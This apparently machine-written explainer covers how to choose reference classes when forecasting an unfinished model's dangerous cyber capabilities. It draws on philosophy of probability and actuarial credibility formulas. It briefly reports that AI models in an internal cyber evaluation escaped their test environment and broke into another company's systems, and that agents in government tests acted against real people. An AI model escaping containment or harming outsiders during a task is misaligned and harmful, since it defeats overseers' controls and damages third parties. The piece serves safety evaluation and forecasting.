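# Choosing reference classes when extrapolating dangerous capabilities from smaller models

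## What is being predicted, and from which earlier models?

Developers of the most advanced AI models try to estimate a new model's dangerous capabilities before they finish building it. Dangerous capabilities are those that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or automating cyberattacks. Because the new model (the target model) is unfinished or not yet started, the evidence has to come from smaller models, older models, or unfinished versions of the target model itself.

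A reference class is the group of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate something about a new case. Doctors use one when they quote a survival rate. A 40-year-old smoker with a heart condition belongs to the groups of 40-year-olds, smokers and heart patients, and each group has its own survival rate. A target model also belongs to several groups, and the predicted score can be quite different depending on which one the forecaster uses.

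### How developers train a model

A language model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn input text into output text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of its training. In the first, pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after mistakes. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Along the way, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which evaluators can test like any other model.

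Post-training comes next, and it shapes how the model reasons, uses tools and responds. Developers train the model further on chosen examples. They also reward it for answers that people prefer or that pass a program's check, as in mathematics and coding. They typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. A checkpoint from before post-training may do badly at long tasks simply because nobody has yet trained it to use tools.

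A model's size is the number of its weights. Its training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. For the standard design, pre-training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of text, so two models of different sizes can have equal compute if the smaller one is trained on more text. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to a summary of the safety report on Inside Privacy, a legal blog.

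For years, most progress came from larger training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer while they answer. Size and training compute therefore describe a model less fully than they used to, which makes it harder to use them to group comparable models.

A model family is a set of models that one developer builds with nearly the same method and data, and that differ mainly in size. Developers often release several sizes at once. The three models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) are a rough commercial example: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI treated all three as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, one level below "Critical" on its scale.

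### What the tests measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the share of tasks the model solves. ExploitBench, for instance, has 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome, and the model must turn each one into a working attack.

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Washington think tank CSIS argues that a dangerous-capability evaluation should measure how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, compared with the tools the actor already has. A model may explain uranium enrichment well, but a novice would still lack centrifuges. In cybersecurity, fewer physical obstacles stand between a test score and the harm, which is one reason the evidence there is richer.

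The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs two kinds of cyber test. Its narrow tasks cover specific skills at four levels of difficulty. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks in which the model must plan and carry out a whole multi-step attack.

Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into making a model show its full ability through prompts, tools or further training. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory bugs. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. A test result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

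Forecasting is difficult because a difference between two models' scores may come from a difference in the testers' effort. To control for this in its narrow tasks, AISI gives every model the same simple scaffold and the same budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. This makes scores comparable over time but, as AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it understates what the models can do. The cap also limits recent models more than older ones, which gain less from a bigger budget.

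### Why forecast when one could wait and test?

Evaluators can test an existing model directly, but they can only infer a future model's abilities from those of present models, as Barnett and Thiergart point out. They doubt that anyone can make such forecasts reliably. Forecasters usually hope that a milder "precursor" ability will appear in time to serve as a warning, but Barnett and Thiergart see no guarantee that it will come first, or that the gap will be long enough to act in. This is a reason not to treat a forecast as proof of safety, but forecasts are still needed because some decisions must be made before the test results arrive.

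On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability in its unreleased model Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of evaluations and expert assessments. It then paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and *Path to Astra* (2026) says that parts of the model's development and release were delayed by several weeks while staff strengthened the safeguards. With a good forecast some months earlier, the company could have had more of those safeguards ready.

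Harm can also come before a model's public release, and a test at that point would be too late to prevent it. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI later described an alignment evaluation that it requires a model to pass before internal use.

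Testing itself also takes time. AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, its hardest range (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The institute also had to suspend its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident, reported in August, in which AI agents acted against real people outside the test. It resumed most evaluation work only around the start of October (AISI, 2026, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*).

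Studies with human participants, which measure how much a model helps people do something harmful, can take months as well. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a shortcut, a regression of the form

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

where U is the extra harm that people can do with the model's help, each BM is a score on a public benchmark, and each β is the weight of that benchmark, fitted to experiments on older models. A new version would need only the cheap benchmark scores, and researchers would keep human trials for spot checks and for cases where the predicted U passes a set limit. The formula is a reference class in disguise: the β's carry the older models' record over to the new one, and they mislead if the new model turns its benchmark skill into harm at a different rate.

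### One case and five groups of earlier models

Suppose a developer is training a new model and wants to predict how many of the 100 tasks in a cyberattack test suite it will complete. Every model gets the same tools and token budget. The developer is predicting the test score, which only loosely tracks the damage the model could do in the world. They could base the estimate on at least five groups of models.

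Smaller models in the same family have the same developer as the target model and nearly the same method and data, but differ in size and training compute. They are cheap to build and available early. Their weakness is that the target may solve tasks on which every smaller model scores zero, though researchers disagree about how often abilities really appear this abruptly.

Checkpoints of the same training run share the model's design, size and data source but differ in the amount of training. They are the closest match to the target model, though they exist only once training is under way. Even late checkpoints can differ noticeably. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later one in 6 of 10. With ten attempts each,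 that gap could be luck, but the later checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

A forecaster might instead take all models of similar compute, which holds the scale of training constant but lets the developer, data, method, post-training and date vary. Even models from the same month can score far apart. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored 32% on ExploitBench in government testing in July 2026. OpenAI reports 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out that month. The comparison is rough because the testers were different and the two models' compute may be too, but a gap that wide makes an average over developers hard to trust.

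The previous frontier generation, meaning the leading models just before the target, shares the target's position at the front of the field and roughly the same state of the art, but is one step behind in size, data and method. The size of that step depends heavily on the test. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the success rate on ExploitGym, another test of turning known flaws into attacks, rose from 30.3% to 42.4%, according to OpenAI. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports larger jumps on the firm's own suites. The average success rate on one of them, CyScenarioBench, rose from 27% to 59%. On another, the rate for easy challenges rose from 14% to 63%, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

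The sharpest break between models came on the Zero Energy range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed (11 runs, according to Constantin). A forecast based only on Sol's result would have put Astra's success rate at zero. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

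The time trend of the best models compares the leading model at each date on the same test and lets everything else vary. AISI tracks this trend using the "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, and the faster one by 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9. AISI's figure for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes at 80% reliability, which would grow in a year to 45 minutes at the slower rate or 94 minutes at the faster one. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

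The choice of starting date has a similar effect. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time for its own cyber measure of 9.8 months starting from 2019 and 5.7 months starting from 2024. Those doubling times mean the measure grows by a factor of 2.3 or 4.3 per year, respectively.

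The table applies all five groups to the developer's suite of 100 tasks. The figures are invented, and the target model is due in six months.

| Reference class | Tasks solved by its members | Rule for the estimate | Estimate for the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller models of the same family | 6, 12 and 24, with a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the target's compute | The score doubles with each tenfold increase in compute | 48 |
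| Checkpoints of the same run | 20 at the halfway point, 25 at three quarters | Straight line to the end of the run | 30 |
| All models of similar compute | 9, 20, 24 and 39 | Average | 23 |
| Previous frontier generation | 30, 36 and 39 | Average | 35 |
| Time trend of the best models | 9 a year ago, 24 six months ago, 39 now | 15 more tasks every six months | 54 |

The estimates range from 23 to 54, although each is calculated correctly. The groups also overlap, with the model that solved 39 tasks belonging to three of them. Part of the difference comes from the rules in the third column. Averaging assumes that the target is typical of its group, while extending a line or a doubling assumes that a pattern continues. The doubling in the top row cannot continue for long, because two more tenfold increases in compute beyond the target would put the score at 192 tasks out of 100.

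The rest comes from the choice of group. Philosophers have proposed general rules for making this choice, and companies and the EU have written practical ones. Suppose the developer has decided to strengthen security before training ends if it expects a score of 50 or more. On these figures, only the time trend would lead it to do so.

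## Is there one correct group of models to compare with?

The five estimates disagree, and we cannot tell from the groups' records alone which group to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They have worked on it since the nineteenth century, mostly with examples about illness and death, and several have proposed rules for choosing a group.

### The narrowest class with enough data

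The English logician John Venn described the problem in 1866. His example is John Smith, a 30-year-old man who lives in India and has cancer. In Venn's made-up figures, 98 out of 100 men aged 30 live another year, compared with 90 out of 100 residents of India and 20 out of 100 men with cancer. Smith belongs to all three classes, so an insurer could defend any of these figures.

Venn preferred the class whose members resemble Smith in as many ways as possible, as long as it is large enough to give a stable average. Each added attribute makes the members more like Smith but leaves fewer of them to average over. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later made this a rule that one should use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. In *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, Thorn calls this the classic response to the problem and notes that almost all later theories adopt some form of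 it.

The developer with the suite of 100 cyberattack tasks could try to follow the rule by starting with the four models of similar compute, which solved 23 tasks on average, and keeping only those that also belong to the previous frontier generation. That leaves one model, which solved 39 tasks. If the developer adds a third condition, such as use of the target's new post-training method, no models are left.

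Reichenbach's rule doesn't specify how many members a class needs before its statistics are reliable, and with so few models the estimate depends on that number. If one model is enough, the estimate is 39. If the developer requires four, it is 23. If the developer requires three, the previous generation (average 35) and the models of similar compute (average 23) both qualify, and the rule gives no answer because neither class contains the other.

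Venn's case also differs in that John Smith is a man of 30, and so belongs to the class, but the target model is not one of the smaller models in its family or a member of the previous generation. To apply the rule strictly, the developer has to define the class as the whole family, or as all frontier models, and treat the tested models as a sample from it. That sample contains only models smaller or older than the target, whereas an insurer's records cover both men who lived and men who died.

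### Classes that overlap

Venn also saw that two classes can overlap without either containing the other. Suppose that nine out of ten English people are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) benefit from it. Should a consumptive Englishman go? Both statistics could be true whether nearly all consumptive English people died there or nearly all recovered. Venn thought that in practice we would use the statistic for people with consumption, but he noted that this choice draws on medical knowledge that the two statistics do not contain.

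In such cases Reichenbach advised making no judgement until someone has collected statistics on the overlap. For the developer, that would mean waiting for more models like the target, or for the target itself.

Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, compares several ways of getting an answer sooner. The philosophers Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng proposed in 2001 to report the smallest interval that covers both figures. If 60% of one class and 70% of the other have some property, the probability for a member of both is somewhere from 0.6 to 0.7. Thorn finds this ad hoc, and proposes a formula that gives a single number. If the rates in the two classes are a and b, the probability is

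ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

For rates of 0.6 and 0.7, this gives 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.12), or about 0.78. The result is higher than either rate because the formula multiplies the odds, and both odds are greater than 1.

When both rates are below one half, multiplying the odds gives a result lower than either rate, which is a problem for dangerous capabilities. The models of similar compute solved 23% of the tasks and the previous generation solved 35%. Thorn's formula combines these into 14%, while Kyburg and Teng's interval runs from 23% to 35%. The one model that belongs to both classes solved 39%, which is above the interval and almost three times the formula's result. Thorn would not apply the formula here, because he restricts it to cases where nothing is known about the overlap. But the example shows how far off either method could have been if nobody had tested that model. Multiplying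 the odds makes sense when the two classes are separate pieces of evidence and the outcome is otherwise as likely as not. Groups of AI models share members, methods and often data, so the formula may count the same evidence for a low score twice.

Venn also noticed a practical danger. An insurer could charge consumptive English people either the English rate or the consumptive rate and still break even, as long as the mix of customers stayed the same. But once customers saw both price lists, they would all apply under the cheaper one. Similarly, a developer that chooses its reference class after seeing the estimates could report 23 instead of 54 and avoid paying for stronger security.

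### Classes that are nearly empty

The preference for narrow classes leads to absurd results if taken literally. The narrowest class containing the target model is the target model alone, where the pass rate for any threshold is either 0% or 100%. Kyburg pointed out another trick in 1961. Someone could form a class from the target and every model that solved fewer than ten tasks, then "infer" that the target will do badly. Philosophers usually exclude such classes by requiring that they be defined by properties that support generalisation to new cases, but Thorn complains that they have mostly not said how to recognise these properties. It is easy to use a milder version of the trick in good faith by leaving out a model with a surprising score because it seems unusual.

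Kyburg dealt with sparse data by giving each class a range instead of a single rate. His rule is to use the narrower class unless its range contains the whole range of the broader one. In Thorn's example, 25% of Californians have a university degree, but all we know about southern Californians is that the figure is between 10% and 40%. The statewide figure falls within that range and is more precise, so under Kyburg's rule we can use it for a southern Californian.

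This is attractive for AI models because it lets a developer set aside weak evidence about a close match in favour of better evidence about a looser one. Suppose the developer thinks that models like the one that solved 39 tasks could average anything from 15 to 65, and that the previous generation as a whole averages 30 to 40. The first range contains the second, so under the rule the developer uses the previous generation. More results might shrink the first range to between 38 and 50. It would then no longer contain the second, and the developer would use the narrower class.

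Thorn objects that a vague range can still contain important information. Suppose 51% of all the balls in a company's urns are red, and we want to know whether a ball from one particular urn of 100 is red. We then learn that 49 of the balls in this urn are white, so the share of red balls in it is between 0% and 51%. This range contains the company-wide figure, so Kyburg's rule leaves the estimate at 51%, which would be right only if every remaining ball were red. Similarly, if 65 of the 100 tasks in the cyberattack suite required internet access that the target model will not have, Kyburg's rule would still allow an estimate of 35, the previous generation's average, although the target would have to solve every remaining task to reach it.

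Overlapping classes also caused trouble for Kyburg's system. According to *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, it returns the range from 0 to 1 when the classes conflict, which gives no information. Kyburg (1983) acknowledged that with an earlier version, it had been hard to be sure one had found the right class.

### Classes that cannot be improved

The American philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that a class is objectively right, whatever anyone happens to know, if it is homogeneous. According to Lehman's *Statistical Explanation*, a class is homogeneous for some outcome if no legitimate way of selecting members from it changes the outcome's frequency. If models of similar compute score differently depending on who developed them, that class is not homogeneous and should be split by developer, then split again until no further split makes a difference. Hanna's *Objective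 Homogeneity Relativized* explains that Salmon wanted to refute Carl Hempel, who had argued that statistical explanations always depend on what we know.

One objection is that objectively homogeneous classes may not exist. Salmon (1974), in *Comments on ‘Hempel's ambiguity’ by J. Alberto Coffa*, discusses Coffa's claim that there are none, and replies that there are at least trivial ones, in which either every member has the property or none does. If the world is deterministic, the trivial classes may be the only ones. A language model's score depends on its weights, the tasks and the random choices made while it answers, so a complete enough description of a model would put it in a class of its own.

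The other objection is that even if homogeneous classes exist, nobody can verify that a class is one. Roth and Tolbert (2025) point out in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* that homogeneity is a condition on every possible split, which can't be checked with finite data. The four models of similar compute solved 9, 20, 24 and 39 tasks. They can be divided into two groups in seven ways, and the two groups have different averages every time. Some of these differences may have a real cause, such as better training data, and others are accidents, but four scores are too few to tell which.

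### Can another theory of probability avoid the problem?

Venn, Reichenbach and Kyburg all based probabilities on frequencies in a class. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that defining "probability" some other way would not remove the reference class problem. He starts from the premise that a theory of probability should explain why probabilities are a good guide to belief and action, then goes through the main alternatives to the frequency theory.

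In the classical theory, a probability is the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible cases. The probability therefore depends on how one divides the possibilities. If the developer counts three equally possible results for the target (under 30 tasks, 30 to 49, and 50 or more), the probability of 50 or more is one third. If it counts each score from 0 to 100 as equally possible, the probability is 51/101, or about one half.

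In the logical theory, a probability is the degree to which some evidence supports a statement. The choice of evidence replaces the choice of reference class. The scores of the smaller models support one estimate and the time trend supports another. Using all the evidence together would settle on one estimate only if there were a unique measure of how strongly that evidence supports each score. The measures that philosophers have constructed depend on choices such as the language in which they describe the evidence.

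In the propensity theory, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, so someone has to specify which conditions define the set-up. "A training run of this size" and "a training run of this size by this developer" are different set-ups and may have different tendencies.

Subjectivists treat a probability as a person's degree of belief. Many add that a rational person's beliefs should match the known chances or frequencies, and then the person has to decide which frequencies to match. Other subjectivists require only coherence, meaning that the beliefs obey the rules of probability. They need no reference class, but coherence alone permits unreasonable beliefs. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, points out that someone who is 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow is coherent as long as they are 1% sure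 that it won't.

Hájek calls such undemanding accounts "no-theory" theories. They include versions of the propensity theory that posit a tendency in the single case but do not explain what determines its strength. These accounts avoid the reference class problem, but they give us no reason to rely on the resulting probabilities. He concludes that any theory informative enough to guide us has its own reference class problem.

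A subjectivist could reply that some forecasters are reliably good even though they cannot explain their method. But the only reason to trust them would be their record on similar questions, and someone would have to decide which past questions count as similar.

### What Hájek's answer gives someone who has to act

Hájek divides the problem in two. The metaphysical problem is what the probability of the outcome really is when different classes give different values, and he thinks it has a solution. Textbooks usually start from unconditional probabilities and define the probability of A given B as P(A and B) / P(B). Hájek instead treats conditional probability as basic. On this view, "the probability that the target solves 50 tasks" is incomplete, like "the distance to Paris". There is one probability given the target's compute, another given its family, and so on. These probabilities do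 not contradict each other, and none of them is the real one.

Hájek concedes that his answer leaves open the epistemological problem of which of these conditional probabilities a person should rely on. His answer is still useful for reporting. If a developer announces an expected score of 35 without naming the reference class, the statement is incomplete, and readers can ask for the class and compare it with others. But the developer still can't use his answer to decide whether to strengthen security now. Ideally it would use the probability given everything it knows about the target, but there are no statistics for that class.

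Writing about medicine, Devanesan argues that calling a patient's risk of a heart attack a degree of belief does not help the doctor arrive at the number. Devanesan's hardest case is a patient who takes two drugs. We may know what each drug does alone, but together their effects could add up, cancel out or cause harm. If nobody knows how the drugs interact, Devanesan argues, there is no rational degree of belief to adopt.

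Developers face a similar problem whenever they change two things at once. They may know from earlier models roughly what ten times more compute does and what a new post-training method does, without having seen the two together. Devanesan's verdict seems too strict here, because the developer has to act, and keeping its existing security is also a decision. The developer can at least check whether the choice of class affects what it should do. If all five estimates in the example had been above 50, it could have strengthened security without settling which class was right, but only one was. Some writers therefore look for practical ways to choose or combine classes. The legal scholar Edward Cheng treats the choice as a problem of statistical model selection, and actuaries use credibility weights to blend a case's own record with the average of its class.

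### Two predictors that disagree on many cases

Roth and Tolbert agree that the problem has no solution for a single prediction. Their paper in *Philosophy of Science* is about people who make many predictions by a fixed method, such as a hospital that estimates every patient's risk of being readmitted. Two methods could fit the data equally well and still disagree about thousands of patients. Roth and Tolbert show that this disagreement need not last, because it can be used to test the methods.

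Suppose two predictors each assign a probability to every case, and their probabilities differ by more than a small amount ε on at least a fraction ε of the cases.

1. Collect the cases on which the predictors differ by more than ε.
2. Divide them into those where predictor A gives the higher probability and those where predictor B does. At least one of the two groups contains a fraction ε/2 or more of all cases.
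3. In that group, compare each predictor's average with the actual frequency of the outcome. The two averages differ by more than ε, so at least one of them must be wrong by more than ε/2.
4. Shift the wrong predictor's probabilities in that group to remove the error. This reduces its Brier score, the average squared difference between its predictions and the outcomes.
5. Repeat until the predictors differ by more than ε on no more than a fraction ε of the cases.

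The process must end because each round lowers a Brier score by at least an amount proportional to ε³, and the score cannot fall below zero.

Suppose various models make 2,000 attempts at various tasks. Predictor A uses only the models' compute, and predictor B uses only their release dates. On 400 of the attempts, A's average prediction is a 20% chance of success and B's is 50%. The models succeeded in 180 of the 400, or 45%, so A's average was 25 percentage points too low and B's was 5 too high. Adding 0.25 to each of A's predictions in this group reduces its mean squared error by 0.25², or 0.0625, on these attempts, and by 0.0125 over all 2,000. We didn't have to decide whether compute or release date defines the right reference class to make this correction.

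Another approach is to train a neural network on all the available features and let it find the right groups. Buchholz argued along similar lines that neural networks might avoid the problem in some cases, because they can learn from very many features without overfitting. Roth and Tolbert disagree, because equally accurate networks often make different predictions about the same individuals. Their own procedure deals with such networks after training.

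Getting two predictors to agree takes a lot of data. Roth and Tolbert calculate that about 34,000 data points would bring two predictors with a squared error of at most 0.1 to within 5 percentage points of each other on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. The calculation leaves out constant factors, so the figure only indicates the order of magnitude.

### Do thousands of tasks count as scale?

A hospital can collect data on 34,000 patients. There are far fewer frontier models than that, but each model can attempt thousands of tasks, so 34,000 attempts are easy to collect. Whether they are enough depends on what the predictors describe.

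Roth and Tolbert's guarantee assumes that the data points are independent draws from the population that the predictors describe. Attempts by the same model are not independent draws from the population of models. If a model had unusually good training data, it will do better than expected on hundreds of tasks at once. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this, which they use when they interview many people in each of a few villages. With k models and m tasks each, the attempts are worth about

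km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent observations, where ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between models. The four models of similar compute in the example suggest a ρ of a little under 0.1. With ρ at 0.1, ten models that each attempt 1,000 tasks provide 10,000 results, which are worth about 99 independent ones. If each model attempts 10,000 tasks instead, the 100,000 results are worth about 100. More tasks hardly help, because the limit is k/ρ, and only more models can raise it.

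Having many tasks does help when the question is about one existing model. Suppose a developer has a checkpoint of the target model, and two predictors disagree about which of 40,000 small tasks it can solve. The developer can run the checkpoint on a random sample of the tasks, use the results to reconcile the predictors, and trust the reconciled predictions for the rest. This could save money when each attempt is expensive to run or grade, but the predictions only cover that checkpoint and tasks like those in the sample.

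A further difficulty with a target that does not exist yet is that the procedure finds errors only where predictors disagree about cases with known outcomes. The developer's doubling rule fits the smaller family members' scores of 6, 12 and 24 exactly. So does a rule in which the increase grows by six tasks with each tenfold step in compute (6, then 12, then 18). The two rules agree on every model tested so far, so the procedure has no disagreement to resolve. But the doubling rule predicts 48 tasks for the target and 96 for a model with ten times the target's compute, while the other rule predicts 42 and 66.

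## How should a new model's own results be weighed against the average of its class?

Most of the philosophers' rules pick a group of past cases and use its average. Once the developer can run the target model on a few tasks, it also has to decide how much weight to give those results. Insurers face this problem whenever a customer has a short record. For more than a century, actuaries have averaged the customer's record with that of similar customers, using methods they call credibility theory.

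### A driver with three accidents

Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, give the example of a driver who had three accidents in five years, or 0.6 a year, in a population that averages 0.2 a year. An insurer that expected 0.2 from this driver would be ignoring the driver's record. But good drivers sometimes have bad luck, so 0.6 is probably too high. The insurer therefore uses a weighted average:

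estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × class average

The credibility factor, Z, is a weight from 0 to 1. If Z is 0.25, the estimate for this driver is 0.3 accidents a year. The rest of the theory is about how to set Z.

Albert Whitney, in *The Theory of Experience Rating*, discussed the question in 1918 for insurance against workplace accidents. Without other information, a machine shop should pay the average rate for machine shops. But a large shop has enough accidents for its own record to be a better guide. (Whitney noted that fire insurers hardly have this problem, because fires are so rare that one building's record tells them little.)

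Whitney reasoned that a shop's own record should count for more if the shop is large, and also if machine shops differ widely in their true risk. If all machine shops were equally risky, any gap between one shop's record and the average would be luck, and the insurer should ignore it. His calculations led to a cubic equation, which he simplified until he had

Z = Pn / (Pn + K)

Here n is the number of workers and P is the accident rate of the class, so Pn is the number of accidents expected at the shop. K depends on how much the shops in the class differ. Whitney thought measuring this for every class was impractical, so he left K to the actuary's judgement.

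Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Credibility theory* describes two branches of later attempts to justify such formulas. In limited fluctuation credibility, insurers work out how much data they need on a customer before they can rely on that customer's record alone. In greatest accuracy credibility, they choose the Z that minimizes the estimate's expected error.

### Where the figure of 1,082 claims comes from

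In limited fluctuation credibility, the actuary first decides how much random variation is acceptable. A common standard is a 90% chance that the observed number of claims is within 5% of its expected value.

1. If claims occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. With n expected claims the standard deviation is √n, which is 1/√n as a fraction of the mean.
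2. For large n the distribution is close to a normal one, and a normal variable is within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean 90% of the time.
3. The standard therefore requires 1.645/√n to be at most 0.05, so n must be at least (1.645/0.05)², or 1,082.

A customer with 1,082 claims gets full credibility (Z = 1). Mahler and Dean admit that this standard is somewhat arbitrary, but they say the method has been useful for decades. Requiring a 95% chance instead of 90% raises the number to 1,537 claims, and requiring a 99% chance of being within 1% raises it to 66,349.

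With fewer than 1,082 claims, the actuary uses the square-root rule, Z = √(n/1,082), so a customer with 270 claims gets a Z of about 0.5. The rule uses a square root because a record with a quarter of the claims fluctuates twice as much, and multiplying it by one half cancels this out. The customer's record then adds no more random variation to the estimate than a fully credible record would.

For tasks that a model either solves or fails, the variance is smaller than in the Poisson case, so the standard for full credibility drops to 1,082 × (1 − p) solved tasks, where p is the success rate. At a 30% success rate, that is 758 solved tasks, or about 2,526 attempted tasks. A model tested on 20 tasks would get a Z of √(20/2,526), or 0.09. For a rare ability with a 1% success rate, full credibility would require more than 107,000 tasks, while ExploitBench has 41.

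The main objection to this Z is that it does not depend on how varied the class is, a factor Whitney had considered essential. *Credibility and Bonus-Malus*, a textbook chapter, has an example in which this makes a large difference to Z. Over three years, a small employer's records for young male staff give an average dental cost of $593 from 30 observations, against $700 in a much larger dataset. The square-root rule gives a Z of 0.49 and an estimate of $647. If the employer instead comes from a population of four groups whose average costs range from $400 to $800, the groups differ so much that a method that accounts for the spread gives a Z of 0.92 and an estimate of $602.

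### Bühlmann's formula

That method comes from the Swiss mathematician Hans Bühlmann. According to *Zeitreise* (2023), a history by the Swiss association of actuaries (SAV), the reinsurer Swiss Re asked him in the 1960s to find out, during a stay in the United States, whether mathematics could be useful outside life insurance, and he reported that it could. In *Experience Rating and Credibility*, a 1965 conference report published in 1967, Bühlmann said that the American credibility formula did an excellent job and gave a short derivation of it that works for any distribution of claims.

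Bühlmann treats each member's true rate as a random draw from the class. The derivation needs two variances:

- W, the average variance within members, measures how much single results vary around a member's own true rate.
- B, the variance between members, measures how much the true rates vary around the class average.

If a member has n results, their average differs from the member's true rate with variance W/n. The class average differs from it with variance B. These two errors are uncorrelated, so the expected squared error of the weighted estimate is

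Z²W/n + (1 − Z)²B

The first term is the error due to luck in the member's own record, and it grows with Z. The second is the error from treating the member as average, and it shrinks as Z grows. The sum is smallest when ZW/n = (1 − Z)B, which gives

Z = n / (n + K), where K = W/B

Dean's *Topics in Credibility Theory* (2005) derives the same formula by weighting each source of evidence by the reciprocal of its variance. K is the number of results at which the member's own record and the class average get equal weight. It is large if single results are mostly luck and small if the members really differ. Z approaches 1 as results accumulate but never reaches it, so the actuary doesn't have to choose a standard for full credibility.

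### Five earlier families and a new model

Suppose that five earlier model families have known success rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% on the developer's cyberattack suite, so the class average is 30%. Each task is either passed or failed, so for a family with success rate p, the variance of a single result is p(1 − p). For the five families this is 0.09, 0.16, 0.21, 0.24 and 0.25, which average to W = 0.19. The families' rates differ from the class average by 20, 10, 0, 10 and 20 percentage points, and the average squared difference, B, is 0.02. K is therefore 0.19/0.02, or 9.5.

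The developer now tries a new model, from a sixth family, on 20 tasks. Z is 20/29.5, or 0.68. If the model solves 12 tasks (60%), the estimate of its true success rate is

0.68 × 60% + 0.32 × 30% = 50.3%

using the unrounded Z. If it solves only 2 tasks (10%), the estimate is 16.4%. In both cases the estimate is closer to the model's own result than to the class average, although 20 tasks would count for almost nothing under the square-root rule.

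The table compares the two methods for a model that solves 60% of the tasks it attempts. For the square-root rule, full credibility requires 2,526 tasks, the number needed at a success rate of 30%.

| Tasks attempted | Z, square-root rule | Estimate | Z, Bühlmann | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.04 | 31.3% | 0.34 | 40.3% |
| 20 | 0.09 | 32.7% | 0.68 | 50.3% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 36.0% | 0.91 | 57.4% |
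| 1,000 | 0.63 | 48.9% | 0.99 | 59.7% |

If the developer strengthens security whenever it expects a success rate of 50% or more, it would do so after 20 tasks under Bühlmann's formula, but still not after 1,000 under the square-root rule.

With 20 tasks, Bühlmann's weighting has the smallest typical error (the square root of the expected squared error), at 8 percentage points. The error is 10 points for the model's own record alone, 13 for the square-root rule and 14 for the class average alone. The square-root rule keeps estimates stable from year to year, which matters to an insurer that doesn't want premiums to jump, but stability seems a weak reason to discount the first signs of a dangerous capability.

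### The link to Bayesian statistics

Mayerson's *A Bayesian View of Credibility* quotes the actuary Arthur Bailey, who complained in 1950 that statistics textbooks treated all prior knowledge as worthless. Actuaries had been using such knowledge for decades, and Bayesian statistics offers a justification for doing so. A Bayesian begins with a prior distribution, which describes how likely each success rate is before any results are seen. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the results to give a posterior distribution. Bühlmann showed that the credibility estimate is the best approximation to the posterior mean that is linear in the member's own average.

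For tasks with two outcomes, the approximation is exact if the prior is a beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. After x successes in n tasks the posterior mean is

(α + x) / (α + β + n)

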